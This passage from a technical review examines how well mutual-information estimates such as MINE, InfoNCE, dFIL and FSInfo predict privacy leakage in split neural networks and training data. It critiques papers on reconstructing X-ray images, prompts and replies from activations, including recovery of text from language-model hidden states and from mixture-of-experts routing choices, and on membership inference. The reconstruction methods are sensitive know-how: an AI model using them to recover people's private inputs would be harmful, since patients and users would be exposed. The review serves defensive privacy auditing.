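The benchmark separates the effects of dimension and information fairly well, and it suggests that large information, rather than the high dimension people often blame, causes these failures. MINE and InfoNCE were accurate on embeddings of 512 numbers that shared 2.3 nats. Both were off by almost 4 nats when Foresti and colleagues tested them with 10,000 samples of Gaussian variables that shared 10 nats and had no more than three dimensions. The table above can't separate the two effects on its own, because dimension and information grow together in it.

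The number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the mutual information I, even when both variables are one-dimensional. For example, let X be drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and let T be the number of the slot it falls into when the interval is divided into M equal slots. Then I = ln M, and an auditor needs at least M = e^I samples to see every slot once.

Information concentrated in a few coordinates also causes rounding errors. A correlation of 0.999999 between two Gaussian variables corresponds to 6.56 nats, and changing it by one millionth changes the mutual information by about half a nat. 32-bit numbers can barely represent such differences. The same 6.56 nats spread evenly over 20 coordinates needs a correlation of only about 0.69 in each, which is easy to measure.

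Mutual information is an average, and some pairs of values can also contribute far more to it than others. Suppose two variables always take the same value, which is one common symbol 90% of the time and one of 1,000 equally likely rare symbols otherwise. A common pair contributes about 0.1 nats and a rare pair 9.2, so the average is 1.0. An estimator that never learns the rare symbols misses most of the mutual information. Foresti and colleagues included a test of this kind. At a true value of 3 nats, MINE was already off by 1.0, compared with 0.25 or less on most of their other continuous distributions.

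High dimension does matter in another way, because it makes a good critic harder to learn. On raw digit images that shared 2.3 nats of information, MINE was off by 0.40 nats and NWJ by 1.36. On raw CIFAR-10 photographs, the critic-based methods failed completely, though they were nearly perfect on the embeddings. Compressing the data first therefore helps even neural estimators, but this benchmark was an easy case for compression because the images shared only their class, which image-recognition networks are built to preserve.

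Saturation also makes comparisons between layers unreliable. If an early layer holds 100 nats about each scan and a late layer holds 20, InfoNCE with a batch of 512 can return about 6.24 nats for both, and the auditor would conclude that the late layer is no safer to send to the server than the early one.

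## Measured layer information and the recovery of inputs

A clinic that splits its X-ray network has to choose where to cut it and how to protect the activations it sends. Comparing mutual-information estimates, in nats, for each option looks like a good way to choose, and researchers have used MINE most often for split inference. Some of them have also tried to rebuild the inputs from the same activations, which directly checks the estimates.

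### Who sees the activations, and how researchers score an attack

Encrypting the connection in split inference keeps out eavesdroppers, but the server must decrypt each activation to use it. The server's owner often supplied the whole network and so knows the client's weights. In split training, the client sends activations for its training records, and the server returns gradients that the client uses to update its layers. The records can leak through these activations during training, before there are finished weights to attack, so this is still input leakage.

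An attacker who knows the client's weights can search for an input whose activation matches the one received. An attacker who doesn't know the weights can instead collect similar inputs and their activations, then train a decoder, a network that turns activations back into inputs.

For images, researchers usually report the mean squared error (MSE) between the original and rebuilt pixels. They also use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and texture in small patches and equals 1 for identical images. For text, they report the share of tokens or prompts recovered exactly, or BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many short word sequences two texts share. These scores are averages over the whole input, so an X-ray rebuilt as a blur with a legible name in one corner scores poorly even though the name has leaked.

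### MINE estimates against reconstructions

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Breakable Is Privacy*, compared MINE with both kinds of attack on two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The client ran the first two blocks of a small convolutional network (CNN) and the first residual block of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. They trained MINE on the classifier's own training data and gave the critic's design only in their published code. As they moved the cut deeper into either network, the estimates generally fell and the reconstructions got worse.

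They then kept the cut fixed and tested ten defences. The table gives MINE's estimates and the MSE of a trained decoder for the unprotected networks and six of the defences. A higher MSE means better protection. SiftFunnel, their own defence, narrows the client's last layer and penalises correlation between the input and the activation.

| Defence | MINE, CNN | Decoder error, CNN | MINE, ResNet-18 | Decoder error, ResNet-18 |
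|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0566 | 0.0017 | 0.9719 | 0.0010 |
| Differentially private training | 0.0623 | 0.0016 | 0.9515 | 0.0060 |
| Noise added to activations | 0.0502 | 0.0172 | 0.9619 | 0.0054 |
| Variational bottleneck | 0.0551 | 0.0042 | 0.9402 | 0.0020 |
| CLUB penalty | 0.0549 | 0.0062 | 0.8927 | 0.0058 |
| Autoencoder | 0.0358 | 0.0542 | 0.9397 | 0.0143 |
| SiftFunnel | 0.0167 | 0.1166 | 0.4772 | 0.1957 |

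Within one network, MINE ranked the versions well. Ordering all eleven versions of the CNN by MINE's estimate and by the decoder's error gives a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means that the two orders match exactly. For ResNet-18 it is 0.84. The agreement is weaker for the attack that searches for a matching input, at 0.79 for the CNN and 0.66 for ResNet-18. That attack depends on how easy the search is as well as on what the activation contains.

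The ranking fails between networks. The unprotected CNN had an estimate of 0.0566, and the decoder rebuilt its inputs with an SSIM of 0.9987. ResNet-18 with SiftFunnel had an estimate of 0.4772, more than eight times as high, but an SSIM of at most 0.30. The two clients send activations of different sizes, about 65,500 numbers per image for the CNN and 262,000 for ResNet-18, so MINE needs a different critic for each, and the estimates depend on the critic as well as on the leak.

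The estimates are also far too low to be the true mutual information. If the CNN's activation carried only 0.0566 nats about the image, then by the PAC Privacy theorem an attacker could pick the right photograph out of 100 at most 6% of the time. But the reconstructions are almost identical to the originals, so an attacker could easily pick the right one, which requires about 4.6 nats. The estimate is therefore at least 80 times too low. Liu and colleagues describe their scale as running from 0 to 1, but mutual information can exceed 1, so they may have rescaled the figures. If they did, nobody can use the figures in a privacy bound.

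SiftFunnel sends a narrow activation, which a module on the server expands. Liu and colleagues also attacked the expanded version on ResNet-18. MINE's estimate rose from 0.4772 to 0.8905, and the decoder's error fell from 0.2790 to 0.0521. True mutual information with the image could not have risen, by the data processing inequality, because the server computes the expanded version from the narrow one. The expansion only makes the information easier for a critic or a decoder to extract. Liu and colleagues consider this attack idealised because it requires full knowledge of the server's part of the model, but the server's owner has that knowledge. The fairer error figure for the defence is therefore 0.0521, which is still 52 times the error without protection.

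Iqbal, Gope and Sikdar (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Split Learning Framework for Smart Grid Load Forecasting*, used MINE without running an attack. Household electricity meters ran the first layers of FEDformer, a forecasting model, and sent the activations to a grid station, which passed them to the electricity company. The critic had layers of 100, 50 and 1 units and trained for 10,000 epochs with a batch size of 100. To calibrate it, the team also measured the input against itself and against pure noise:

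| Input compared with | MINE estimate |
|---|---|
| Itself | 9.12 |
| Activations | 3.32 |
| Activations plus noise | 2.6 |
| Noise alone | 1.83 |

Iqbal and colleagues concluded that the layers leak little, because the estimate of 3.32 is much closer to the 1.83 estimated for noise than to the 9.12 estimated for a perfect copy. But the true value for unrelated noise is 0, so the 1.83 is entirely error, probably from a critic that memorised its training pairs. The true value for an exact copy of continuous data is infinite, so 9.12 is not a real maximum. Four of the five numbers describing each hour encode the date and time, which are not secret, so the estimate includes information about the date and time as well as the household's electricity use.

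They suggest that a client could estimate the mutual information for each batch and decide whether to send it, but they do not show which estimate would be safe. In their one set-up, weakening the noise by raising ε from 0.5 to 5 increased the estimate from 1.86 to about 3.3, the value without noise, and it stayed there for larger ε. At ε = 0.5, the forecasts' mean absolute error was 36% higher than without noise.

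### When the client's layers are deterministic

Liu and colleagues justify using mutual information with a short argument. Because the client's layers are a fixed function, I(X;T) = H(T), so a defence should reduce the entropy of the activation. They put this into Fano's inequality in bits, with M possible inputs:

P(wrong reconstruction) ≥ (H(X) − H(T) − 1) / log₂ M

The algebra is correct for discrete inputs, but the bound gives no protection when every photograph produces its own activation, which is the case that matters. H(T) then equals H(X), and the right-hand side is negative, so the bound allows an attacker who never makes a mistake. That is consistent with the near-perfect reconstructions but not with a MINE estimate of 0.0566. Reducing the entropy of the activations helps only once different photographs share an activation.

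The argument also fails for defences that add noise to the activation. Noise raises H(T) because the same photograph can produce many activations, but it lowers I(X;T). A defender who measured leakage by H(T) would conclude that noise makes attacks easier, but in the experiments, noise made the decoder's error on the CNN ten times higher.

In the follow-up *Golden Partition Zone*, Liu and Zhu (2025), two of the same researchers, keep the deterministic assumption and study where to cut the network. They argue that the activation's entropy drops sharply once the layers begin to group inputs by class, and they bound it with the formula for a Gaussian of the same spread. That formula gives continuous entropy, which depends on the units. Multiplying a 128-number activation by 10 adds 295 nats to the bound, although an attacker can undo the change by dividing by 10. They reply that, once the numbers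 are rounded, a simple correction converts continuous entropy to discrete entropy. But the correction assumes a smooth spread of activations, and a finite set of photographs gives separate points.

Their experiments are more useful than the theory. They rebuilt images accurately from the last of six blocks of a vision transformer, so cutting the network at a deep layer does not by itself protect the input. That block still outputs 257 vectors of 128 numbers, and most of these vectors describe a particular patch of the image. Across three types of network, cutting where the activations had begun to cluster by class, or later, gave more than four times the reconstruction error of an early cut.

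### Fisher information: a measure without a critic

A critic has to learn from samples how activations depend on inputs. Someone who has the network can compute this dependence directly. The Jacobian J is the table of how much each number in the activation changes when each number in the input changes slightly. If the client adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the activation, the Fisher information matrix is

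F = JᵀJ / σ²

Large entries in the Fisher information matrix F mean that a small change in the input stands out against the noise. Maeng, Kariyappa and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Controlling Split Layer Privacy Leakage Using Fisher Information*, summarise the matrix for split inference as diagonal Fisher information leakage (dFIL), the average of the d diagonal entries of F, one for each number in the input.

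The advantage of dFIL is that it comes with a bound on reconstruction error. The Cramér–Rao inequality, a standard result in statistics, says that an unbiased estimate of the input has a covariance of at least the inverse of F. (Unbiased means that the guesses for any given input average out to that input.) Averaging over the input's numbers gives

mean squared error ≥ 1/dFIL

If a layer outputs a pixel plus noise with standard deviation 0.1, dFIL is 100 and the mean squared error is at least 0.01, the variance of the noise. Maeng and colleagues consider a dFIL of 1 nearly perfect privacy for pixels between 0 and 1, because the error is then at least 1.

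The theorem covers only unbiased attackers, which excludes most practical attacks. Someone who guesses 0.5 for every pixel never has a squared error above 0.25, however small dFIL is, and an attacker who knows what X-rays look like can do much better. dFIL is also an average over pixels, so it can hide local leaks. Suppose 1% of the pixels contain a patient's name and each has a Fisher information of 100, while the rest have almost none. Then dFIL is about 1, the level of nearly perfect privacy, but an attacker can estimate the name's pixels to within about 0.1.

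Maeng and colleagues tested dFIL against a biased attacker that prefers smooth images. On ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, reconstructions got worse as dFIL fell, and none succeeded once 1/dFIL reached 10. With a late cut, the attack failed at every noise level, so dFIL sometimes overstated the risk. With a cut in the middle of the network, adding enough noise to enforce a 1/dFIL of 10 reduced accuracy from 93.08% to 17.75%. Adding a narrow layer before the cut and a training penalty on the network's sensitivity brought it back to 86.93%. With a cut after the first layer, accuracy was only 13.57% even with both additions.

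Deng, Lu and Duan (2025), in *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis*, convert the same matrix into an entropy. Their measure, FSInfo, is

FSInfo = (1/2d) × average of [ln det F − d ln(2πe)]

They define a leak as the certainty of the strongest unbiased attacker's guess. The attacker must be unbiased because one who always guesses the same grey image is perfectly certain but has learned nothing.

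FSInfo can also be used to approximate mutual information. When the noise is small, the mutual information between the input and the noisy activation is approximately h(X) + d × FSInfo, where h(X) is the continuous entropy of the input. For one standard Gaussian coordinate passed on with noise of 0.1, this gives 2.30 nats, and the exact value is 2.31. With noise of 1 it gives 0, while the exact value is 0.35, so the approximation fails when the noise is large relative to the signal.

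For fixed layers, changing the noise level σ shifts every layer's FSInfo by the same amount, so it cannot change their ranking. This is a practical advantage over true mutual information, whose ranking of layers can change when σ varies widely. However, rescaling a single layer changes its FSInfo. To save time, Deng and colleagues shrink the images first and use only the diagonal of F. Dropping the off-diagonal entries can only increase the determinant, so this shortcut tends to overstate the leak.

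They compared FSInfo with the error of a trained decoder at four cuts in each of two networks. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.99 in both networks, stronger than for 1/dFIL, a distance-based correlation measure, or a mutual-information estimate from a standard software package. Four points per network is little evidence, but it supports using FSInfo to rank cuts. FSInfo also fell early in training and later rose again. They attribute the rise to memorised training data, but the measure is computed from test images and does not distinguish memorisation from general sensitivity to inputs.

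### Training against a mutual-information penalty

A defender can also add the information estimate to the training objective, so that the network learns its task while sending less information about the input. MINE is a poor choice for this because it estimates a lower bound on the mutual information. Training the network to reduce that bound may remove information from the activation, or it may only rearrange the information into a form the critic can't detect. In the second case, a better critic or decoder might still recover the input.

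An upper bound lies above the true value, so pushing it down forces the true value below a lower ceiling. Defenders need this direction, because they want to limit every attacker. A lower bound suits someone trying to prove that a leak exists. The variational bottleneck uses the Barber–Agakov upper bound. The client turns its activation into a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate, draws a random value from that Gaussian, and sends only the result. The average KL divergence from a standard Gaussian then limits the information:

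I(X;T) ≤ average over inputs of Σ ½ (μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

The sum runs over coordinates. If μ varies between inputs like a standard Gaussian and σ is 0.1, each coordinate carries 2.31 nats, and the bound also gives 2.31. If the client multiplies both μ and σ by 3, the information stays the same but the bound rises to 5.25. The bound can be loose, but it cannot fall below the true value. Minimising it also removes the needless scaling.

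*From Prompts to Responses* (Gu, Ye and Liu, 2026) uses this penalty in a split language model. The client runs the first four and last four layers, and the server runs everything in between, so it sees neither the prompt nor the reply as text. Both still leak, because the server knows the original public weights of the client's layers, and fine-tuning changes them only a little. Using those weights and 50 examples of similar text, the paper's attack rebuilt prompts and replies with an average BLEU of 0.868 for Llama 3.2 3B on financial questions. Giving the client six layers at each end lowered the score only moderately, to 0.726.

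The penalty alone protected prompts well but replies much less. Prompt BLEU fell from 0.844 to 0.026, while reply BLEU fell from 0.891 to 0.308. Another attack, which ran the server's last activation through the public final layers, reached a reply BLEU of 0.785 with the penalty and 0.800 without it. The penalty limits the information that enters the server's layers, but their output must still be good enough to produce a useful reply. Gu and colleagues therefore add a term that pushes the client's final layers away from their public version, and an adapter that carries information from the first layers to the last without passing it to the server.

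The combined defence cut the average BLEU from 0.868 to 0.017. Answer quality, measured against reference texts with METEOR, fell from 0.56 to 0.516. Results were similar in most of the nine model-dataset combinations. The exception was Qwen 2.5 7B on general instructions, where the score stayed at 0.27 and the penalty alone did better, at 0.139. The defence also slowed inference by 18% to 25%.

Gu and colleagues prove that their bound limits any attacker's reconstruction. The proof assumes that the client draws fresh noise when it uses the model, and their threat model excludes the gradients the server sees during fine-tuning. The formula covers one activation vector, but the server receives one per token, so the limit for a whole prompt adds up over its tokens. They report the defence's results as attack scores rather than values of the bound, and a low BLEU score means only that the attacks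 they ran did badly.

In experiments by Liu and colleagues on the CNN, the variational bottleneck and a penalty based on CLUB, another estimator designed as an upper bound, both raised the error of the search attack more than a hundredfold. A trained decoder still rebuilt the images with SSIMs of 0.98 and 0.99. CLUB needs the distribution of activations for a given input. When a network has to learn that distribution, the estimate may fall below the true mutual information.

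### What people can recover from language models

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that each layer of a language model almost surely keeps the whole prompt, but how much computation it takes to recover the prompt remains uncertain. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) studied this for GPT-2 small in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*. They assumed an attacker with the model's weights and the final layer's activations at every position, and tested ten-token prompts from web pages. A gradient-based search recovered 66.9% of 450 prompts exactly, and a longer search that considered more candidate tokens recovered 97.5% of 200 prompts. On a shared set of 100 prompts, the longer search recovered 96% and took 30.6 seconds per token, while Nikolaou and colleagues' SIPIT algorithm recovered all of them and took 0.65 seconds per token.

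Most errors were on common words and punctuation, such as "the" and the comma, whose representations lie close together. The search recovered names, digits and technical terms almost perfectly. Słowikowski and Majewski suggest that random passwords may therefore be easier to recover than ordinary prose, though they did not test this. An attacker who hasn't seen the original can also check whether a recovery succeeded by running the recovered text through the model and comparing activations. By the end of a prompt, the accumulated mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger for failed recoveries than for correct ones. Słowikowski and Majewski did not test defences, longer prompts or larger models.

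Some much smaller signals reveal nearly as much. In each layer, a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Nuriyev and Kulp (February 2026) showed in *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text* that the list of chosen experts is enough to recover most of the text. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI that picks 4 of 32 experts in each of its 24 layers. A decoder given the choices for one token at a time identified 63.1% of tokens, and one given the choices for 32 tokens together identified 91.2% of 10 million tokens held out from training.

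The decoder had trained on 100 million tokens with their expert choices, and the attacker saw the choices in all 24 layers of the same model. Nuriyev and Kulp did not test whether a decoder works on other models or measure its accuracy with fewer layers. Replacing some of the choices with random ones made the decoder less accurate but did not prevent it from recovering text. A company that splits a model across several machines may expose these choices to whoever runs one of those machines.

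Expert choices are discrete, so their entropy can be estimated without a critic by counting how often each set of experts occurs. The estimated entropies of the 24 layers add up to 206 bits per token, or 143 nats, which is a ceiling on what the choices can reveal. Identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes at most 12.2 nats, so we cannot assume the signal is too small to carry the text. The ceiling alone does not prove a leak, because the choices also depend on context and repeat one another between layers.

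### Using layer estimates to rank options

An engineer who has fixed the network and the cut can reasonably use MINE to compare defences if the activation size, critic, data and training time also stay the same. Measuring shuffled pairs shows how much of the estimate is error, and repeating the run with different random starts shows which differences are large enough to trust. Very close estimates should count as ties. On ResNet-18, the estimates were 0.9397 for the autoencoder and 0.9402 for the variational bottleneck, but the decoder's error was seven times higher with the autoencoder.

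When an engineer is choosing between cuts at different depths, the activations usually differ in size, and FSInfo is probably a safer first guide because it needs no critic. The engineer should then attack the best few cuts with both a trained decoder and a search, because a defence that stops one can fail against the other.

None of these rankings shows how much leakage is acceptable, and none can replace the limit that comes from the noise the clinic's own device adds.

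## Whether layer information tracks what a model remembers of its training data

The estimates so far concern the scan a network is currently processing. A hospital that publishes its network has more reason to worry about the patients whose scans it used for training. The information a layer holds about its input, I(X;T), is far easier to estimate than the information the weights hold about the training set, I(S;W), so a dependable link between the two would make audits much easier.

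### Two networks that separate the leaks

Suppose an engineer gives a tanh network random weights and never trains it. Every layer still holds the full 9.21 nats about which of 10,000 equally likely scans it is processing. But the engineer chose the weights without looking at any patient's record, so I(S;W), the mutual information between the training data and the weights, is 0.

In the opposite case, a trained network shows its users only a label, "pneumonia" or "healthy". If it calls 1,000 of the 10,000 scans pneumonia, the label carries 0.325 nats of information about the scan. Suppose one healthy patient's scan was mislabelled as pneumonia in the training set and the network memorised it. The network answers "pneumonia" for that scan if it trained on it and "healthy" otherwise. An attacker who has the scan and can see that the lungs look healthy can find out with one query whether the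 patient was in the training set. That one answer changes the mutual information by about 0.0002 nats, which is too little for any estimator to detect.

The two leaks can also change in opposite directions through a network. By the data processing inequality, information about the input cannot increase from one layer to the next, but information about whether a scan was in the training set can, because each later layer has its own weights, which were also shaped by the training set. An early layer might process the mislabelled scan like any other, while the last layer gives it the memorised label.

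So neither leak implies the other. They might still be correlated in networks trained in practice, but only experiments can show whether they are.

### The extended Fano bound

The best evidence for a link comes from Jha and colleagues, who combined a theorem with an experiment. In the theorem, an attacker has a pool of N candidate records, and the training set D is a random selection from the pool. The attacker sees the network's outputs or activations, Y, and marks each candidate as in or out. The ordinary Fano inequality concerns a guess that is either right or wrong, but an attacker who gets 95 of 100 candidates right has still done a lot of damage. The extended version therefore allows up to α mistakes. Let V(α) be the number of ways to pick at most α candidates from the pool. In bits,

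P(more than α mistakes) ≥ (H(D) − I(D;Y) − 1 − log₂ V(α)) / (N − log₂ V(α))

The proof adds up what remains uncertain about the true list of members once the attacker has made a guess:

1. Whether the attacker made more than α mistakes is a yes-or-no question, worth at most 1 bit.
2. If the attacker made α mistakes or fewer, the true list differs from the guess in at most α places. That leaves V(α) possible lists, or log₂ V(α) bits.
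3. If the attacker made more mistakes, at most N bits remain, one per candidate.

The data processing inequality then replaces the information in the attacker's guess with the information in Y.

Suppose a separate fair coin flip decides whether each of 100 candidates goes into the training set, so H(D) is 100 bits. If an attacker guessing the selection is allowed 10 mistakes, log₂ V is 44.1. When Y carries no information about the selection, every attacker makes more than 10 mistakes at least 98% of the time. That guarantee falls to 62% when Y carries 20 bits, and disappears at 55 bits or more.

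Jha and colleagues trained four networks on each of three image datasets: CIFAR-10, GTSRB (German traffic signs) and SVHN (house numbers). They estimated the mutual information between each network's inputs and outputs, then ran membership inference attacks that learn from similar models trained by the attacker. The table gives the ranges across the four networks.

| Dataset | Estimated information, nats | Success of the strongest attack | Correlation |
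|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.01 down to 1.17 | 0.83 down to 0.65 | 0.966 |
| GTSRB | 2.29 down to 1.21 | 0.98 down to 0.46 | 0.996 |
| SVHN | 1.09 down to 0.40 | 0.98 down to 0.47 | 0.955 |

The abstract swaps the correlations for GTSRB and SVHN. That matters little, but the correlations have larger problems.

### Why the correlations are weak evidence

The theorem and the experiment use the same symbol for different quantities. In the theorem, D is the selection, a list of which candidates went into the training set. In the experiment, Jha and colleagues estimated I(X;T) for the last layer, which is how much the output reveals about the input image.

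The estimate is also too small to be the quantity in the theorem. Suppose coin flips choose the members from a pool of 1,000 candidates, and an attacker classifies 83% of the candidates correctly. The attacker must then have at least 342 bits, or 237 nats, of information about the selection. The estimate for the CIFAR-10 network was 2.01 nats, so an attack that good would be impossible if the estimate measured the theorem's quantity.

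A worked example in the paper contains the same confusion in its assumption that an untrained network has zero mutual information between its input and output. That is correct for the selection, because training has not happened yet, but wrong for the image, because an untrained network usually preserves information about its input.

The estimator is also doubtful. Jha and colleagues added a little noise to the weights to keep the information finite, then estimated three entropies from the distances between neighbouring data points and combined them. In Foresti and colleagues' benchmark, a method of this kind failed with 64 coordinates, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. Even if the correlations were solid, they would not be evidence about MINE, because Jha and colleagues did not use it or another variational bound.

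Each correlation is computed from only four networks. The usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.955 from four points runs from −0.07 to 0.999. The three attack variants on each network don't add independent evidence, because they use the same four information estimates.

Finally, the paper does not explain how the four networks for each dataset differ. If some trained for longer, that alone could produce the pattern. Long training tends to make outputs more extreme, which separates the inputs more sharply and raises the estimated information. It also tends to make a network unusually confident on its training records, which most membership attacks exploit. The link could be real within one family of networks, but an auditor usually has one network and one estimate, with no related networks for comparison.

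### Measuring memorisation layer by layer

In *Towards Characterizing and Limiting Information Exposure in DNN Layers*, Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2019) used retraining instead of mutual information. They split the training images of each of three datasets in half and trained a seven-layer network on one half, the private one. Then they took each layer in turn, froze the others, and retrained that layer twice: once on the private half alone, which lets it overfit, and once on both halves, which doesn't favour either. Each time they measured the gap, meaning the average loss on the other half minus the average loss on the private half. The exposure score for a layer is

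(gap after private half − gap after both halves) / gap after private half

If the gaps are 1.0 and 0.37, the score is 0.63.

The first layer scored lowest on all three datasets. The last convolutional layer scored highest, at 0.63 for handwritten digits, 0.63 for pictures of clothing and 0.5 for CIFAR-10. Mo and colleagues point out that input leakage has the opposite pattern, because inputs are easiest to rebuild from the activations of the first layers. They suggest running the last layers inside a protected area of a phone's processor, which added about 2% to time and memory in their tests. An engineer who chose which layers to protect by their input leakage would have protected the first layers instead.

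The score measures how far a layer can overfit when retrained, which is not quite the same as what the original layer had stored. It is also an average over records, so it can't identify the few that the network has memorised. Usynin and colleagues make the same objection to all definitions based on this gap.

The gap can even have the wrong sign. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) studies a linear model in which one useful direction stands out among many irrelevant ones. Suppose there is a single training record, with 50,000 irrelevant coordinates and a useful one whose variance is 1,000 times larger. By the paper's formulas, the best model after one training step has about 5% of the test error of a model that always predicts zero. Yet it predicts about 49 for its own training record, whose correct value is 1. The gap is negative because the model does far worse on the training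 record than on new ones, but anyone could identify the training record from such an extreme prediction.

### Sliced mutual information

Wongso, Ghosh and Motani (2023), in *Using Sliced Mutual Information to Study Memorization and Generalization*, measure sliced mutual information, which is easier to estimate in high dimensions than ordinary mutual information. They project each activation onto a random direction, which gives a single number, and estimate the mutual information between that number and the label. They then average the estimates over 1,000 random directions. Each estimate involves only one-dimensional data, where nearest-neighbour methods work well.

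The researchers replaced some of the training labels with random ones, at ratios of 0, 0.2 and 0.4, to force networks to memorise. A network can learn a random label only by memorising the record. With more random labels, the sliced information between the activations and the labels fell in every hidden layer. It fell more in deep layers than in early ones, and the early layers settled sooner. In the last hidden layer, it was also lower in networks with a larger gap between training and test accuracy.

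In Jha and colleagues' experiment, more information went with more leakage, but in Wongso and colleagues' experiment, memorisation lowers the estimate. The results are compatible because the first experiment measures information about the input and the second measures information about the label. Wongso and colleagues explain the fall geometrically. To fit wrong labels, a network has to place records of different classes close together, so a random direction separates the classes less well. They also warn that estimates can't be compared across networks or datasets because the scale differs. An auditor can therefore learn little from a single sliced estimate.

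They also suggest sliced information between the input and a layer as a finite substitute for I(X;T), but it would be a poor one for wide layers. In *Curse of Slicing*, Semenenko, Butakov and colleagues (2025) calculate it for pairs of Gaussian vectors in which each coordinate of one matches a coordinate of the other. As the match approaches a perfect copy, the true mutual information grows without limit, but with 100 coordinates the sliced version never exceeds about 0.005 nats. Slicing projects the two vectors onto random directions, which almost never line up in a 100-dimensional space, so most of the projected pairs are nearly unrelated even when the vectors are identical. This maximum shrinks as the layer gets wider, so a wide layer would look safer than a narrow one just because of its width.

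### MINE on training gradients

*Real-Time Privacy Risk Measurement with Privacy Tokens for Gradient Leakage* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies MINE directly to training records. A gradient lists the weight changes that would reduce a network's error on a batch of records. Hospitals that train a network together may share gradients instead of scans, but an attacker who intercepts a gradient can sometimes rebuild the batch.

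A second network compresses each gradient into a short vector, which Meng and colleagues call a privacy token. Their critic receives this vector and the monitored network's intermediate output for the batch. They report the estimate for matching pairs minus the estimate for shuffled pairs, averaged over 200 batches. They tested four image networks at seven points in training, each time trying to rebuild an image from its gradient.

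The table shows some results for two of the networks, using the first of the two compression methods. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures how close the rebuilt image is to the original, and a higher value means a better reconstruction.

| Network | Stage of training | MINE estimate | PSNR, decibels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0 (untrained) | 0.03 | 15.1 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 60 | 4.15 | 12.4 |
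| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 200 | 3.31 | 8.1 |
| Four-layer network, faces | 0 (untrained) | 0.0006 | 42.8 |
| Four-layer network, faces | 10 | 2.27 | 32.0 |
| Four-layer network, faces | 100 | 1.28 | 16.7 |

The estimate was almost zero for the untrained networks, where the attack worked best. Meng and colleagues call this unexpected and attribute it to the random starting weights, but they still conclude that their estimate tracks the attacks closely. It does so only late in training, when the estimate and the attacks' success both fall. Across all seven stages, the rank correlation between the estimate and the PSNR is −0.39 for the four-layer network, −0.68 for LeNet, −0.86 for a third network and 0.07 for the fourth. An auditor who relied on the estimate would usually have ranked the stages in roughly the wrong order.

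The lower bound still held, but the critic had missed a connection that the attack easily exploited. This makes their advice to add little or no noise to late gradients risky. It relies on a low estimate and the failure of one kind of attack, and neither rules out a better attack.

Results about gradients also don't address the hospital's question, because someone who downloads the finished network sees only the weights, which thousands of gradients produced together.

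### Quantities that do concern training data

I(S;W) measures the right thing, but it is usually infinite when the records take continuous values and training is deterministic, for the same reason that I(X;T) is. In 2020 Thomas Steinke and Lydia Zakynthinou proposed a version that is always finite, called conditional mutual information. Collect n pairs of records, and toss a fair coin for each pair to decide which of the two goes into the training set. Then assume that everyone can see all 2n records and that only the coin tosses, U, are secret:

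CMI = I(U;W | the 2n records)

The coin toss that chooses a record from each pair has an entropy of ln 2 nats, so 1,000 pairs can contribute at most 693 nats. A training procedure scores 0 if it ignores its data and 693 if its weights reveal the chosen record in every pair.

Farokhi and Kaafar (2020), in *Modelling and Quantifying Membership Information Leakage in Machine Learning*, measure the information that a model's weights carry about whether a given record was in the training set. They prove that this information goes to zero as the training set grows. The proof requires, among other conditions, that the training objective have a single best solution, which is generally not true for neural networks.

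They also relate leakage to attack success. Let ρ be the KL divergence between the weights one gets with the record and without it, added up in both directions and averaged over records. Their theorem limits an attacker's success rate to ½√ρ. As printed this can't be right, because it gives a success rate of 0 for a model that leaks nothing, and guessing is right half the time. The proof leaves out the factor of one half for even odds. With that restored, the limit is

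P(correct) ≤ ½ + ¼√ρ

so an attacker facing a model with ρ = 0.04 can be right at most 55% of the time.

Bombari, Achille and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Differential Relational Privacy and its use in Question Answering*, study what a model reveals about a record's content rather than whether the record was in the training data. For a record containing a name and a phone number, they measure how much the weights reveal about the number to someone who already knows the name. They divide this into information about the number on its own and information about its link to the name. A model could learn the format of phone numbers, or even which numbers exist, without revealing whose they are. They prove that ε-differential privacy caps the total at ε nats per record, and they say that estimating it directly on real models is challenging.

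A useful model may need to score well above zero on these measures. In 2021 Gavin Brown and colleagues studied learning problems in which each record is a list of d yes-or-no features. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization* (2025) recounts their result that some accurate learners must retain an amount of information about a single record that grows in proportion to d, most of it irrelevant to the task. Roughly, the learner sees one example of a rare group and cannot tell which features define the group, so it has to keep nearly all of them to recognise the next member. A hospital that sees one case of a rare disease is in a similar position. An auditor therefore can't treat all the information in a model's weights about its training data as a defect.

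### One trained model is one sample

An auditor who runs one network on 10,000 scans gets 10,000 pairs (x, t) for estimating the information in a hidden layer. The same network gives only one pair (S, W) for estimating I(S;W), the information its weights hold about its training set, because the hospital drew one training set and trained once. MINE can't work with one pair because it has to compare true pairs with shuffled ones. An InfoNCE estimate can't exceed ln K, where K is the number of pairs, so with one pair it can't exceed 0.

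Running the finished network on more scans doesn't help, because it produces new values of X and T but no new S or W. The auditor would have to draw new training sets and train a new network on each. Even with 1,000 networks, a guaranteed lower bound that assumes nothing about the data can be at most about 19 nats, by McAllester and Stratos's theorem. The result would also describe the training procedure on average, not the particular network the hospital releases.

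Measuring memorisation can also require many training runs. Usynin and colleagues note that calculating Feldman's measure directly takes at least as many runs as there are records. A faster method leaves out many random records at once, so each run provides evidence about all of them, though it still needs several hundred to a few thousand runs for a large dataset. Influence functions use the curvature of the loss to estimate the effect of removing a record, without retraining, but several studies found that these estimates agree poorly with actual retraining.

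To compute their measure, Farokhi and Kaafar train many models with a record and many without it, fit a Gaussian distribution to each set of weights, and calculate the KL divergence between the two distributions. A Gaussian over a million weights needs a covariance matrix with a trillion entries, so this method works only for small models.

### Aiming the critic at one bit

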